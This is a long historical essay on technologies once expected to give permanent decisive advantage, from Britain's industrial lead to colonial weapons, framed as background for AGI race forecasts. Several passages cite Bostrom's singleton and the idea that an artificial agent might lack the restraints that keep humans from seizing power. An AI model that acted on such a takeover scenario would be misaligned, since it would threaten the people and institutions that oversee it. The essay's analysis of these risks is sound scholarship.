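# Past technologies expected to give their holder permanent decisive advantage

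## What a permanent decisive advantage is, and how a prediction of one can be tested

Since the Industrial Revolution, governments, officers and writers have repeatedly expected a new technology to settle the contest between the leading states in favour of whichever had it first. They have held such expectations, some far stronger than others, about steam-driven industry, the machine gun, the all-big-gun battleship, the long-range bomber, the atomic bomb, the missile shield and the guided weapon. The latest candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Whether the earlier forecasts were right depends a good deal on what counts as settling the contest.

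The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" its current meaning in *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has one when its technological and other advantages suffice for "complete world domination". Bostrom was writing about projects to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A slightly lower standard is more useful for history, where a decisive advantage can mean enough power to impose one's will on every rival, including other great powers. A great power here is a state with the industry and armed forces to fight a serious war against the strongest state of its time. A country that can overrun all its neighbours but must still bargain with one equal does not have a decisive advantage.

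The margin is always relative to what rivals have. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might be far from enough today. It also warns that domination may be much harder to achieve than the ability to threaten destruction, a distinction that matters a great deal for nuclear weapons.

Writers disagree about whether the will to use an advantage belongs in the definition. Bostrom treats having an advantage and using it as separate questions. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, requires an actor to have both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing its own development. Pimpale's example is an engineered disease that spares only a chosen few. A terrorist group might release it but a democracy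 would not, so under this definition the disease gives a democracy no advantage. This definition is sensible for assessing future threats, but for studying the past it is better to keep ability and will separate. Pimpale's definition would exclude a state that held overwhelming weapons and declined to use them, which would be one of the most informative cases.

### Decisive and permanent

A permanent advantage is one that rivals can never match or neutralise. A lead can be very long without being decisive. Bostrom recounts that China kept a monopoly on silk production for more than two thousand years, with the death penalty for anyone who revealed the technique or took silkworms abroad. The Romans paid heavily for the cloth and never learned to make it. Around AD 300 a Japanese expedition seized silkworm eggs and four Chinese girls, whom it forced to explain the craft, and Byzantium began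 production in 522. No weapon has given its owner a monopoly of comparable length, but silk never gave China power over Rome. The American atomic monopoly lasted only four years, but Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in that time, or been in a position to get one.

A single successful copy of the technology refutes a prediction of permanent advantage, but the prediction can never be confirmed, because the lead could still end later. In practice, researchers can check only whether the lead lasted as long as the forecaster said it would, or long enough for the holder to get what it wanted.

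A holder might also use a decisive lead to make its advantage permanent. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) described how an agency with a decisive technological lead could prevent others from catching up, above all in the technologies essential to its own security. The result would be a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom thought it might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar tools let it suppress challengers from within. If that is right, a lead of a few years could be enough to secure a permanent advantage, provided the holder acted within those years.

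### How leads end

Leads have ended, or failed to benefit the holder, in three ways. Rivals copied the technology, rivals found a way to reduce its effect, or the holder could not turn military power into the political results it wanted.

Copying means that a rival builds or acquires the same technology. The lag is the time between the holder's first working example and the rival's. Bostrom compared lags in six Cold War races between the United States and the Soviet Union: the fission bomb, the fusion bomb, the satellite, human spaceflight, the intercontinental missile, and the missile carrying several separately aimed warheads. The shortest lag was about one month, for human spaceflight, and the longest was about sixty months, for multiple warheads. The Soviet lag on the fission bomb was 49 months. Spying, published research and the demonstration that the technology could be built all helped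 the side that was behind. These lags are a poor guide to copying in general, because both superpowers had large scientific establishments and strong reasons to watch each other. Europeans, for example, needed more than a thousand years to master porcelain.

Bostrom calls imitation a "headwind" for the leader, but says it need not grow stronger as the lead widens. A state that lags too far behind may lack the skills and equipment to adopt the leader's advances. A leader that far ahead might also be able to prevent leaks or sabotage its competitors.

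Measuring the lag between first examples also leaves out diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to others, within a country or across borders. Armies are often slow to learn what a new weapon can do, so a state can be the first to build one and still benefit from it late. Regens, Uttley and Vandepeer point out in *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future* that aircraft, tanks and submarines together transformed warfare between 1914 and 1918, but few commanders at the time saw them as more than novelties.

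A countermeasure is a weapon, tactic or policy that reduces the value of a rival's technology without copying it. The most important one in modern history is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state whose missile submarines can survive a first strike needs only enough remaining warheads to make the attacker lose more than it gains, even if the attacker's forces are larger, more accurate or otherwise superior. Pimpale describes three ways an attacker could overcome this capability. It could remove the victim's ability or will to order retaliation, for instance by killing the leadership; destroy every missile and submarine before launch; or make retaliation bearable with shelters for its own population or a working missile defence. A new technology that achieves none of these is not decisive against a nuclear power.

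Even if no rival copies or counters a weapon, it may not achieve what its owner wants. Regens and colleagues cite the advanced anti-tank weapons of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, which were devastating on the battlefield but did not necessarily bring victory. They say much the same of Operation Barbarossa, the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, and suspect that attackers tend to underestimate how well a large opponent can recover if it has time.

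Sometimes the holder does not press its advantage. Bostrom lists several reasons: states rarely risk what they have for a chance at much more, they are unsure what would follow, they accept moral limits, and conquest is expensive. The winning group could also split. If sixty people out of a hundred seize power and shut out the other forty, nothing stops thirty-five of the sixty from then shutting out the remaining twenty-five, and a smaller faction from doing the same again. Each of the original hundred therefore has some reason to keep the existing rules. Bostrom argues that these restraints might not apply to an artificial agent as they do to human organisations.

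All this is easiest to trace for a single weapon. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, improves over time and finds uses across most of an economy. It has no single arrival date from which to measure a lag, and much of the benefit goes to whoever adopts it widely, who may not be the inventor. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found a standard objection to the comparison, which is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology and AI is a general-purpose one. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it breaks down, because we can learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why. The same reasoning applies to older precedents, as long as the differences are kept in view.

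### Four questions and three traps

Four questions make cases as different as a battleship and a missile shield comparable:

1. What exactly did people predict, and who predicted it?
2. How long was the lag?
3. How did rivals respond?
4. What did the holder gain in the meantime?

Who made the prediction matters because a minister defending a budget, a firm selling a weapon and a novelist have different reasons to exaggerate. What the holder gained also matters, because a brief lead can still win a war or a favourable treaty, and the winner may keep the gains after the lead has gone.

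Few officials have predicted literal permanence, and overstating their predictions makes them easier to refute. Current claims about AI show how much the wording varies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), wrote that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage", which is a claim about the size of the advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes two claims about duration. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", which is a possibility that depends on what the holder of the lead does. An Anthropic pitch deck made a stronger claim, that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", but this was a forecast about firms in a market.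 Evidence against any one of these claims would not refute the other two.

Choosing the cases is harder, because writers like to retell the story of the wonder weapon that disappointed, so a collection of famous examples will contain too many failures. In 1925 the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart rightly identified aircraft, tanks and submarines as important but, as Regens and colleagues note, overrated poison gas. A list of failed predictions would include only the gas. It would also leave out forecasts that were too timid, such as the Roman engineer Frontinus's view that engines of war had already reached their limits. Regens and colleagues conclude that new military technology since the First World War has tended to disrupt the existing order for a while rather than transform it, with nuclear weapons as an exception. They base this judgement on well-known examples rather than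 a count of all the weapons that states introduced, so it cannot supply a failure rate.

Even a complete list would have a further bias. If a past technology had given one state permanent command over all the others, there would no longer be several competing great powers. Anyone living in a world that has them will therefore find no permanent winner in the record, however likely one was. This makes the absence of a past winner weaker evidence than it sounds. The record is more useful for showing how leads closed, because one can then ask whether the same mechanisms would work on a new technology.

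Whether a lead is decisive also depends on the opponent. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. When Katja Grace (2014) ran the online discussion *Superintelligence 7* on Bostrom's chapter, one participant cited Cortés and Pizarro as proof that a few hundred men with better technology could take an empire, and had done so twice. Others answered that European diseases did much to defeat the empires and that local rebels joined the Spanish in large numbers. Whatever the role of disease and rebels, the Spanish faced opponents who lacked the industry to copy their arms in the time they had. A great power has that industry almost by definition. The conquests therefore show that a wide enough gap can be decisive, but not that a single invention opens such a gap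 between great powers. The two sides disagree about whether AGI would do so.

### Why the question now concerns AGI

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes an all-out race driven by the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". That expectation rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and its capability rises rapidly. This could widen a lead faster than rivals could close it. Expecting the advantage to endure is itself dangerous, since a rival that expects lasting subordination has more reason to act early.

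Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows why with a simple model. Two states divide something valuable in round after round, without end. After the first round the rising state's chance of winning a war goes up by an amount Δ and stays there. War destroys a fraction *d* of the value at stake. If the states care enough about the future, the declining one prefers to fight at once whenever

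Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war would destroy a fifth of the value, for example, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to make war the declining state's better option. Both sides would do better with a peaceful bargain, but the rising state cannot bind itself to honour one once it is stronger. The argument depends heavily on the shift being permanent, because a state that expected to catch up within a few years would lose only those years by waiting.

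Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), similarly concludes from cases running from ancient Greece to the Cold War that major war becomes more probable when a leading state sees its decline as "both deep and inevitable". Leaders act on what they expect, so a mistaken forecast of permanence can be as dangerous as a correct one. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, applies this reasoning to AGI. According to the RAND version of the study, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, a preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for developing it first.

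## Britain's industrial lead and the countries that overtook it, 1774–1990

In the late eighteenth century Britain had the most advanced spinning machines, steam engines and ironworks in the world, and Parliament tried to keep the new technology at home. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (David Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major laws passed between 1695 and 1799 against exporting machinery or taking industrial skills abroad. An act of 1749 made it a crime to entice a worker in any British manufacture to emigrate. Acts of 1774 and 1781 covered textile tools and machines, and acts of 1785 and 1786 covered the metal trades. The mathematician Charles Babbage recalled in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, a chapter republished in 2023, that the reason given was a fear that foreigners would use the improved machines to compete with British manufacturers.

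Machine designs left Britain despite the laws from the start. James Hargreaves patented the spinning jenny, which let one worker spin many threads at once, in June 1770. Joseph Hague sailed from Liverpool in May 1774 and built the first known jenny in Philadelphia within about a year. In 1788 Pennsylvania voted £100 to a John Hague, who may have been the same man. Samuel Slater, a young Derbyshire mill worker, read about the award in a newspaper and decided to leave for America. He carried the design in his memory, so customs officers could not have found it by searching his trunk for machine parts. He then set up cotton spinning in Rhode Island.

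Machines were much less useful without mechanics. When someone shipped a spinning mule to Philadelphia in 1783, Joseph Hague could not put it together. As late as 1824, British experts disagreed before a parliamentary committee about how easily foreigners could copy a machine. The London engineer Henry Maudslay thought the French needed only drawings from an encyclopaedia. Manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow said they would need a full-size example, and the millwright William Fairbairn said that the French had obtained English machines but "failed in setting them to work". French agents therefore recruited workers outside British factories by offering high wages. Thousands of British artisans moved to the Continent between 1815 and 1870, according to *The emigration of British lacemakers to continental Europe* (Bensimon, 2019). Many of the lacemakers went to Calais, where they could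 sell to French customers without paying duty.

Enforcement was weak. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could even insure it, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's notes on Jeremy's later research. That research, *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977), describes a policy that became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce, partly because Britain now had a machine-building industry that wanted foreign customers. Babbage complained that the law sacrificed this industry to other manufacturers. Parliament repealed many of the prohibitions in 1824, including those on emigration, but controls on exporting machinery lasted until 1843.

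Americans had copied the spinning jenny within five years of its patent, but the United States took more than a century to overtake British industry. The time between the first British and American machines was a very poor guide to how long Britain's lead would last.

### How the order changed

The economic historian Paul Bairoch produced the standard estimates of each country's share of world manufacturing. The shares below are from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, and the index of industrial output per head (Britain in 1900 = 100) is from Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*.

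| | Share of world manufacturing, 1880 | Share, 1900 | Output per head, 1880 | Per head, 1900 | Per head, 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.9% | 18.5% | 87 | 100 | 115 |
| United States | 14.7% | 23.6% | 38 | 69 | 126 |
| Germany | 8.5% | 13.2% | 25 | 52 | 85 |

By 1913 the United States was far ahead, with Germany second and Britain third, as American Affairs' *Analogy and Strategy* reports.

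Total American output rose from 64 per cent of Britain's in 1880 to 128 per cent in 1900. About two thirds of that change came from output per head, which rose from 44 to 69 per cent of the British level, and the rest came from faster population growth. The average American still produced less than the average Briton in 1900, but the United States was ahead in total output because it had nearly twice as many people. Germany also passed Britain because it had more people, and its output per head was still only about three quarters of Britain's in 1913.

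Britain's industrial output per head still rose by about a third between 1880 and 1913, and at the start of the twentieth century the country ruled an empire of 12.7 million square miles, much of it taken from societies without modern industry. But even in 1880 Britain made less than a quarter of the world's manufactures, which was never enough for it to dictate terms to the other great powers.

Industrial leadership did not turn into military power by itself. In 1914 the United States had the largest industry in the world but only 164,000 men under arms, fewer than Japan or any of the European great powers.

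### Two explanations of who leads

In the *leading-sector* view, a technological breakthrough creates a few industries that grow much faster than the rest of the economy. The country that innovates first in them has close to a monopoly and earns exceptional profits, which help pay for further innovation and international power. It keeps its position until rivals master those industries or the next breakthrough happens elsewhere. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in FAI's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, summed up the historical claim as "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

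Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offered a different account in the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and the computer do little for an economy until businesses reorganise around them. Factories, for example, gained most from electricity after they gave each machine its own motor, which also required better machine tools. Adapting a technology to hundreds of trades takes many competent engineers, not just a few brilliant inventors. Countries therefore benefit from institutions that train engineers widely and turn their knowledge into common methods and standards, so that a solution found in one industry works in another. Mechanics' institutes did this with evening lectures during the first Industrial Revolution, and computer science degrees did it in the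 late twentieth century. Productivity then rises across the economy, usually decades after the invention, and the country that has spread the technology most widely takes the lead.

The two theories differ on what a government should protect. If leading sectors matter most, Britain was right to guard its machines but did it badly. If Ding is right, the machines mattered less than the supply of people who could build, repair and adapt them, and the mule that nobody in Philadelphia could assemble is a small piece of evidence for that. Ding does not claim to explain all of Britain's rise. In a podcast published by ECIPE (2025), a trade-policy think tank, Ding said the book is about the narrower question of how technology drove that rise, if it did.

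### Germany, the United States and Japan

Germany is the leading-sector theory's best-known case. Its firms dominated the synthetic dye industry before 1914, and its chemists were the best in the world. Read strictly, the theory implies that Germany should have become the leading economy, but the United States did. Ding's explanation is that Americans applied basic chemical processes across many more industries, according to *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding. Broadberry and Burhop's *Comparative Productivity in British and German Manufacturing Before World War II* provides independent support for the idea that Germany's strengths were narrow. It found that output per worker in manufacturing was broadly similar in Britain and Germany from 1871 to 1938, despite a substantial German lead in heavy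 industry.

For the United States, Ding emphasises machine tools and interchangeable parts. Machine tools cut or shape metal, and those accurate enough to make identical parts are as useful for making sewing machines as for making guns. American manufacturers spread these methods through one industry after another in the late nineteenth century. Electricity fits the general theory well but came too late to explain this change of leader. Ding and Dafoe (2023) point out in *Engines of power* that American electrification did not take off until the 1920s. By then the United States had been ahead for at least twenty years.

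Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that the American policy establishment feared in the 1980s that Japan would become the leading economic power through consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japanese firms did dominate important parts of both industries. But American businesses used computers more widely, and the United States had the productivity boom in the 1990s. Ding and Dafoe calculate that in 2000–05 the United States still had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan. This is the most useful of the three cases for distinguishing between the theories, because Japan had a real lead in innovation but never overtook the United States.

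David Kang, one of the reviewers, has a simpler explanation, that Japan was too small. Kang overstates the American population of the time, but Japan had only about half as many people, so it would have needed twice the American output per head to match America's GDP. Ding replies that economic size and efficiency matter in combination, and that Japan came close on both. Its GDP peaked at 71 per cent of the American figure in the early 1990s, and its GDP per head at about 85 per cent. These two figures cannot be measured in the same prices, because with half the population and 85 per cent of the GDP per head, Japan's economy would have been only a little over 40 per cent of the size of America's. The 71 per cent figure probably reflects a very strong yen, so Kang's objection is stronger than Ding allows.

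Population alone is not enough either. In 1860 China made almost exactly as much as Britain, but its output per head was a sixteenth of Britain's and it was no match for Britain in war. Population seems to limit how powerful a country can become, and the spread of technology determines how close it gets to that limit. This would also explain why Kang takes China more seriously than Japan as a challenger. With four times the American population, China needs only a quarter of American output per head to match the size of the American economy.

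Natural resources are another possible explanation. *American Affairs* attributes the American and German rise mainly to scale, meaning land and raw materials as well as people. In *Slouching Towards Utopia?*, DeLong finds the resource argument unsatisfactory, because shipping was cheap and Britain had dominated cotton spinning without growing any cotton. His other possible explanations are British labour relations, schools, and banks that failed to raise capital for large industrial firms. Poor technical education would fit Ding's theory, but a shortage of capital would be a separate cause, and the national totals don't show how much each contributed.

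Other reviewers worry about hindsight. Drezner now agrees that scholars paid too much attention to leading sectors, but doubts that anyone can identify a general-purpose technology before it has transformed the economy. Wei and Solingen make a similar point about institutions, since Ding does not specify in advance which kinds of training will work. The argument could then become circular, with a country's lead taken as proof that its institutions were good at spreading technology. Ding answers the first criticism by using patents to measure how many fields a technology has reached, and accepts that the second needs more work. He also tests the theory on a wider group of countries, which helps, but it is still much weaker at forecasting than at explaining the past.

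None of these leads put its holder permanently beyond a rival's reach. Britain's lasted for decades and ended when larger countries learned to use the same technology as well or better. Japan's lead in electronics never gave it overall leadership. The American lead is harder to reconcile with inevitable decline. The United States was first in manufacturing by 1900, and Ding puts China's GDP in 2025 at only about 65 per cent of America's. The United States has led for more than a century, although for much of that time other great powers could resist its demands.

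### Electricity and military power

Economic leadership differs from the ability to win wars. Ding and Dafoe tried to connect the two by studying how armed forces adopted electricity from the mid-nineteenth century to the end of the First World War.

People at the time expected electric weapons. In 1896 one publication predicted rays of destruction that would revolutionise warfare, and the inventor of the Gatling gun thought a powerful enough electrical weapon would bring world peace. The rays were never developed, but electricity changed war through searchlights, telephones, radio, the control of naval guns and, less directly, factories that could produce many more weapons. British radio intelligence helped defeat German submarines in the First World War.

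Armed forces were slow to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and the British fleet had radio by 1900, but the Royal Navy's worldwide network was still patchy in 1914. The German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board ship.

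Ding and Dafoe also argue that general-purpose technologies most benefit armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them. Other scholars expect these technologies to narrow military gaps, since private firms develop them and anyone can buy them. To support their argument, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia. The Russian military trained scientists, subsidised electrical firms and jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904, one of the first uses of electronic warfare. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported its high-voltage transformers, and when war cut off the imports, its industry could not replace them. At Tannenberg in 1914, where the Germans took 100,000 prisoners, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Germans could also read Russian marching orders, because the Russians lacked the skill to encrypt their messages.

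To check whether Russia lagged simply because it was poor and badly organised, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, a narrower technology from the same period. Russia did much better there. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the first submarine minelayer in 1912. In the Baltic, one class of its boats sank eight merchant ships, while British submarines sank fifteen. The comparison is clever but imperfect, because Russian submarines also suffered from a dependence on German engines. Comparing Britain with Russia is also weak evidence about rivals that both have strong electrical industries, as Britain and Germany did. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case.

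If AI followed electricity's timetable, counting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, the slow phase could last until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe offer this as a rough guide, and note some evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner. Wei and Solingen raise a more basic doubt. They ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and might drive its own spread. In Ding's account, a technology spreads slowly because training enough people takes decades, but one that could do the engineers' work might not have to wait for them.

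## Steamships, quinine and machine guns: industrial powers against weaker societies, 1839–1914

Industrial technology was overwhelming against countries without factories, although it never gave Britain command over Germany or the United States. Colonial powers held 10.8 per cent of Africa in 1876 and 90.4 per cent in 1900, according to figures by the geographer Alexander Supan, reproduced in *Colonial expansion 1876*, a page from India's ocean information service, INCOIS. Most of that territory was still under foreign rule fifty years later. Of all episodes since the Industrial Revolution, this one gives the strongest support to the idea that a technological gap can bring lasting domination.

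Estimates of Europe's share of the world's land depend on whether they include former colonies. The historian Daniel Headrick, in *Imperialism and Technology* (2010), quotes an estimate that Europeans controlled 35 per cent in 1800 and 84.4 per cent in 1914. A Gresham College lecture gives 55 per cent for 1800 and 67 per cent for 1878, but it counts Europe itself and everything European states had ever owned, including the independent United States. The 1914 figure must also include former colonies, because China, the Ottoman Empire, Persia and the few other countries that Europeans had never colonised account for roughly the remaining sixth. If former colonies are included throughout, the share rose from 55 per cent in 1800 to 67 per cent in 1878 and 84 per cent in 1914. This is a smaller rise than the usual figures show, but more than half of it came after 1878.

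### Headrick's explanation

Historians had argued for decades about why Europeans wanted colonies. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), Headrick asked how they were able to take so many so quickly and at so little cost. He credited a set of inventions that each removed a different obstacle.

Disease had kept Europeans out of the African interior for four centuries. When a British expedition steamed up the Niger in 1841, fever killed more than forty of its roughly 150 Europeans. In 1854 the steamer *Pleiad* went up the same river with a crew who took quinine daily as a preventive, and all the Europeans survived. Steamers also solved the transport problem, since they could travel upstream, against the wind and in water too shallow for ocean-going warships.

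Industrial powers then gained breech-loading rifles, which take the cartridge at the rear of the barrel, so a soldier could reload quickly while lying down. These rifles were accurate to almost half a mile in any weather, according to CCCOnline's history textbook *Technology*. The Maxim machine gun, which Hiram Maxim invented in the 1880s, fired about ten rounds a second. Telegraph cables let European governments direct the colonies they had won. A letter to India by sailing ship had taken months, but by the 1870s a telegram took hours.

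These tools depended on one another. An expedition could not use its Maxim guns inland if fever killed its members on the coast. Headrick describes technology as necessary but not sufficient to explain the conquests, and says that motives and local conditions also mattered.

### The *Nemesis* and Omdurman

The First Opium War began in 1839, after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium at Canton. The East India Company sent the *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer from John Laird's yard at Birkenhead. It carried two 32-pounder guns and drew only about six feet of water when fully loaded.

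On 7 January 1841 the British attacked the forts at Chuenpi, which guarded the river approach to Canton. They landed about 1,500 men, and the steamship *Nemesis* shelled a fort and then entered a shallow bay where 15 war junks lay at anchor. One of its first rockets hit a large junk, which blew up. By the end of the day the British had destroyed eleven junks and killed about 280 Chinese. The British had 38 wounded and no dead.

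In 1842, steamers towed the British fleet up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where it blocked the Grand Canal, which carried grain north to Beijing. This forced the Chinese emperor to make peace, which a battle at the coast could not have done. The court accepted the Treaty of Nanking, gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports and paid 21 million silver dollars. Chinese builders had tried to copy the steamers during the war, but they had no marine engines, so men inside their paddle-wheel warships had to turn the wheels.

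The battle of Omdurman, outside Khartoum, shows the gap on land nearly sixty years later. The Mahdist state had ruled most of Sudan since 1885, when its army took Khartoum from an Egyptian garrison under the British general Charles Gordon. In 1898 Herbert Kitchener led 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers against it. His engineers had laid a railway across the desert to supply them and brought gunboats past the Nile rapids in pieces. Kitchener had 44 artillery guns and 20 Maxim machine guns on land, and another 36 artillery guns and 24 Maxims on the river.

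On 2 September about 50,000 Mahdists attacked across open ground in daylight. Artillery opened fire on them at nearly 3,000 yards, and very few came within a few hundred yards of the British line. About 11,000 of them died. Kitchener's force lost 48 dead, 21 of them from one cavalry regiment that charged with lances into a hidden mass of infantry. Kitchener had feared a night attack, and the Mahdist ruler, the Khalifa, made his own defeat worse by not launching one. But the campaign cost only about £2.4 million, and Sudan did not regain its independence until 1956.

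Two and a half weeks after the battle, Kitchener went up the Nile to Fashoda and found a French officer, Jean-Baptiste Marchand, with little more than a hundred men. Kitchener could have destroyed them in minutes, but he negotiated because Marchand represented a great power. The weapons that had decided Sudan's future in a morning had little effect on the dispute with France, which gave way that November mainly because the Royal Navy was much stronger than the French fleet.

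### Ethiopia and Japan

Some societies escaped colonization. In 1868 a British force marched into Ethiopia, defeated Emperor Tewodros II and left. According to an essay from Sea Lion Press, Ethiopia was still weak from more than a century of civil war, most of its princes turned on Tewodros, and some of his army's guns were matchlocks, a centuries-old design.

Menelik II, who became emperor of Ethiopia in 1889, spent years buying arms. According to Forgotten Weapons' *The Gras in Ethiopia*, France supplied rifles to obstruct Italian expansion, and Russia supplied them to help a fellow Orthodox country. Italy also sold him large numbers until relations broke down. The military history blog Weapons and Warfare puts the total at perhaps 100,000 breech-loaders, mostly single-shot models that Western armies had first used within the previous thirty years.

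Italy invaded from its colony in Eritrea with about 20,000 men and 56 guns, according to the South African Military History Society. The contingents listed in the encyclopedia entry *Battle of Adwa* add up to 82,000 Ethiopian riflemen, about 20,000 men with spears and swords, and 42 guns. On 1 March 1896 the Italian brigades lost touch with one another during a night march, and the Ethiopians defeated them one at a time. Around 6,000 of the Italian force died, and Ethiopian losses were similar, so Menelik won because he had enough modern rifles to take advantage of his larger army, not because his rifles were better. The terrain also helped him, since gunboats could not reach the highlands. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

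Japan went further and acquired the industry as well as the weapons. American warships forced it to open its ports in 1853–54, and in 1868 reformers took power in the name of the Meiji emperor. They abolished the feudal domains in 1871, introduced conscription in 1873, hired foreign engineers and built arsenals, railways and shipyards. By 1880 Japan had a service rifle of its own design. In 1905, 37 years after the Meiji takeover, it defeated Russia, a European great power. British yards had built every battleship Japan used to destroy the Russian fleet at Tsushima, because Japan could not yet build its own.

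Ethiopia and Japan had access to arms that others lacked. They could buy them because the industrial powers competed with one another for customers and influence. The Mahdists could not buy them because Britain controlled Egypt and the Red Sea coast. Samori Touré, who fought the French in West Africa from 1882 to 1898, had smiths who could copy repeating rifles by hand, but only a few each week.

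Besides money and markets, a country needed a government that could direct them. China bought modern warships and built arsenals from the 1860s, but when Japan attacked in 1894, China's northern fleet fought almost alone while most of the southern ships stayed away. A country also needed time. Egypt began to build factories and a modern army early in the nineteenth century, but by 1841 the European powers had helped the Ottoman sultan cap that army at 18,000 men. Japan had decades before it faced a major war.

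### The Brussels Act

European governments understood that the arms trade threatened their position. An article in Small Wars Journal describes how their armies sold off old rifles whenever they adopted a new one, and how many of the old rifles reached Africa through coastal and Saharan traders. African buyers' weapons were usually a generation behind, but the gap was much smaller than when they had fought with spears.

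In 1890 seventeen states, including the United States, Persia and the Ottoman Empire, agreed in Brussels on a treaty against the slave trade. The text, printed in The London Gazette in May 1892, opens with a list of the best means of ending the trade: steamboats on the inland waters, railways, telegraph lines, and limits on importing firearms, "at least of modern pattern". These are nearly the same tools that Headrick lists, except that the treaty also sought to keep modern guns in the hands of the industrial powers.

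The ban covered Africa between 20 degrees north and 22 degrees south. Importers had to leave firearms in a public warehouse, and officials were not to release rifles, magazine guns or breech-loaders, even in pieces. Colonial forces were exempt, and travellers could get a licence for self-defence. Traders could keep "ordinary powder and flint-lock guns" in private warehouses, so Africans could still buy the weapons that European armies had discarded half a century earlier.

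Guns did feed slave raiding, so the humanitarian reason for the ban was not simply a pretext. But the historian Felix Brahm, in *Banning the sale of modern firearms in Africa* (2021), concludes that the ban "served joint imperial interests", and traces it partly to a naval blockade of East Africa shortly before the conference. The ban worked only where the powers shared those interests. French and Russian rifles still reached Menelik in Ethiopia, although Ethiopia lay well inside the zone and both countries had signed the treaty. According to *A new history of commodities* (Arms, Beads and Cloth), diplomats in Brussels signed a further protocol in 1908 that prohibited even the possession of weapons meant for Africans, which suggests that the first ban had not kept modern guns out.

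### How the domination ended

Rifles and the tactics for using them spread anyway. In 1921 Berber fighters in the Rif mountains of Morocco killed around 10,000 Spanish soldiers in a few weeks, and Spain and France then needed several hundred thousand men to defeat them. Aircraft restored some of the industrial powers' advantage for a time. Menelik had kept Ethiopia independent, but Italy returned in 1935 with bombers and poison gas and occupied the country until 1941.

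Colonial control became more expensive as resistance grew. Putting down the Iraqi revolt of 1920 cost Britain about £40 million, perhaps seven times as much as the reconquest of Sudan after adjusting for inflation. By the late 1950s France had more than 400,000 soldiers in Algeria. They largely beat the guerrillas in the field, but Algeria still became independent in 1962. Headrick writes in his later history that "power over nature may be permanent, but power over people is often ephemeral". He ends the book with the same paradox in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where armies with complete control of the air lost to insurgents on the ground.

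Mass politics was at least as important as guns in ending colonial rule. Around a thousand senior British officials could govern more than 300 million Indians only because Indians served as soldiers, clerks and police. From 1920, the Indian National Congress built a movement of millions who refused to cooperate. After sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied in 1946, British ministers could no longer count on Indian forces to hold the country. Two world wars had also left the colonial powers in debt, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted to preserve their empires.

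Colonial domination lasted sixty to eighty years in most of Africa, 132 years in Algeria, counting from the first French landing, and nearly two centuries in India. This was far from permanent, but long enough for the colonial powers to take land, labour and minerals on a vast scale, and many of the people they conquered died before it ended.

### Weak empires and the conquistadors

Europeans built overseas empires long before the steamship. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that from about 1500 to 1750 they expanded without any general military superiority. They sent small expeditions, relied on local allies and credit, and kept mostly to the sea, where the great Asian land empires had little interest in challenging them. When the East India Company went to war with the Mughal emperor in the 1680s, it lost and had to beg for pardon and pay a fine.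 Disease greatly helped Europeans conquer the Americas. Sharman also doubts that technology alone explains European expansion in the nineteenth century, when governments had come to see colonies as a mark of great-power status.

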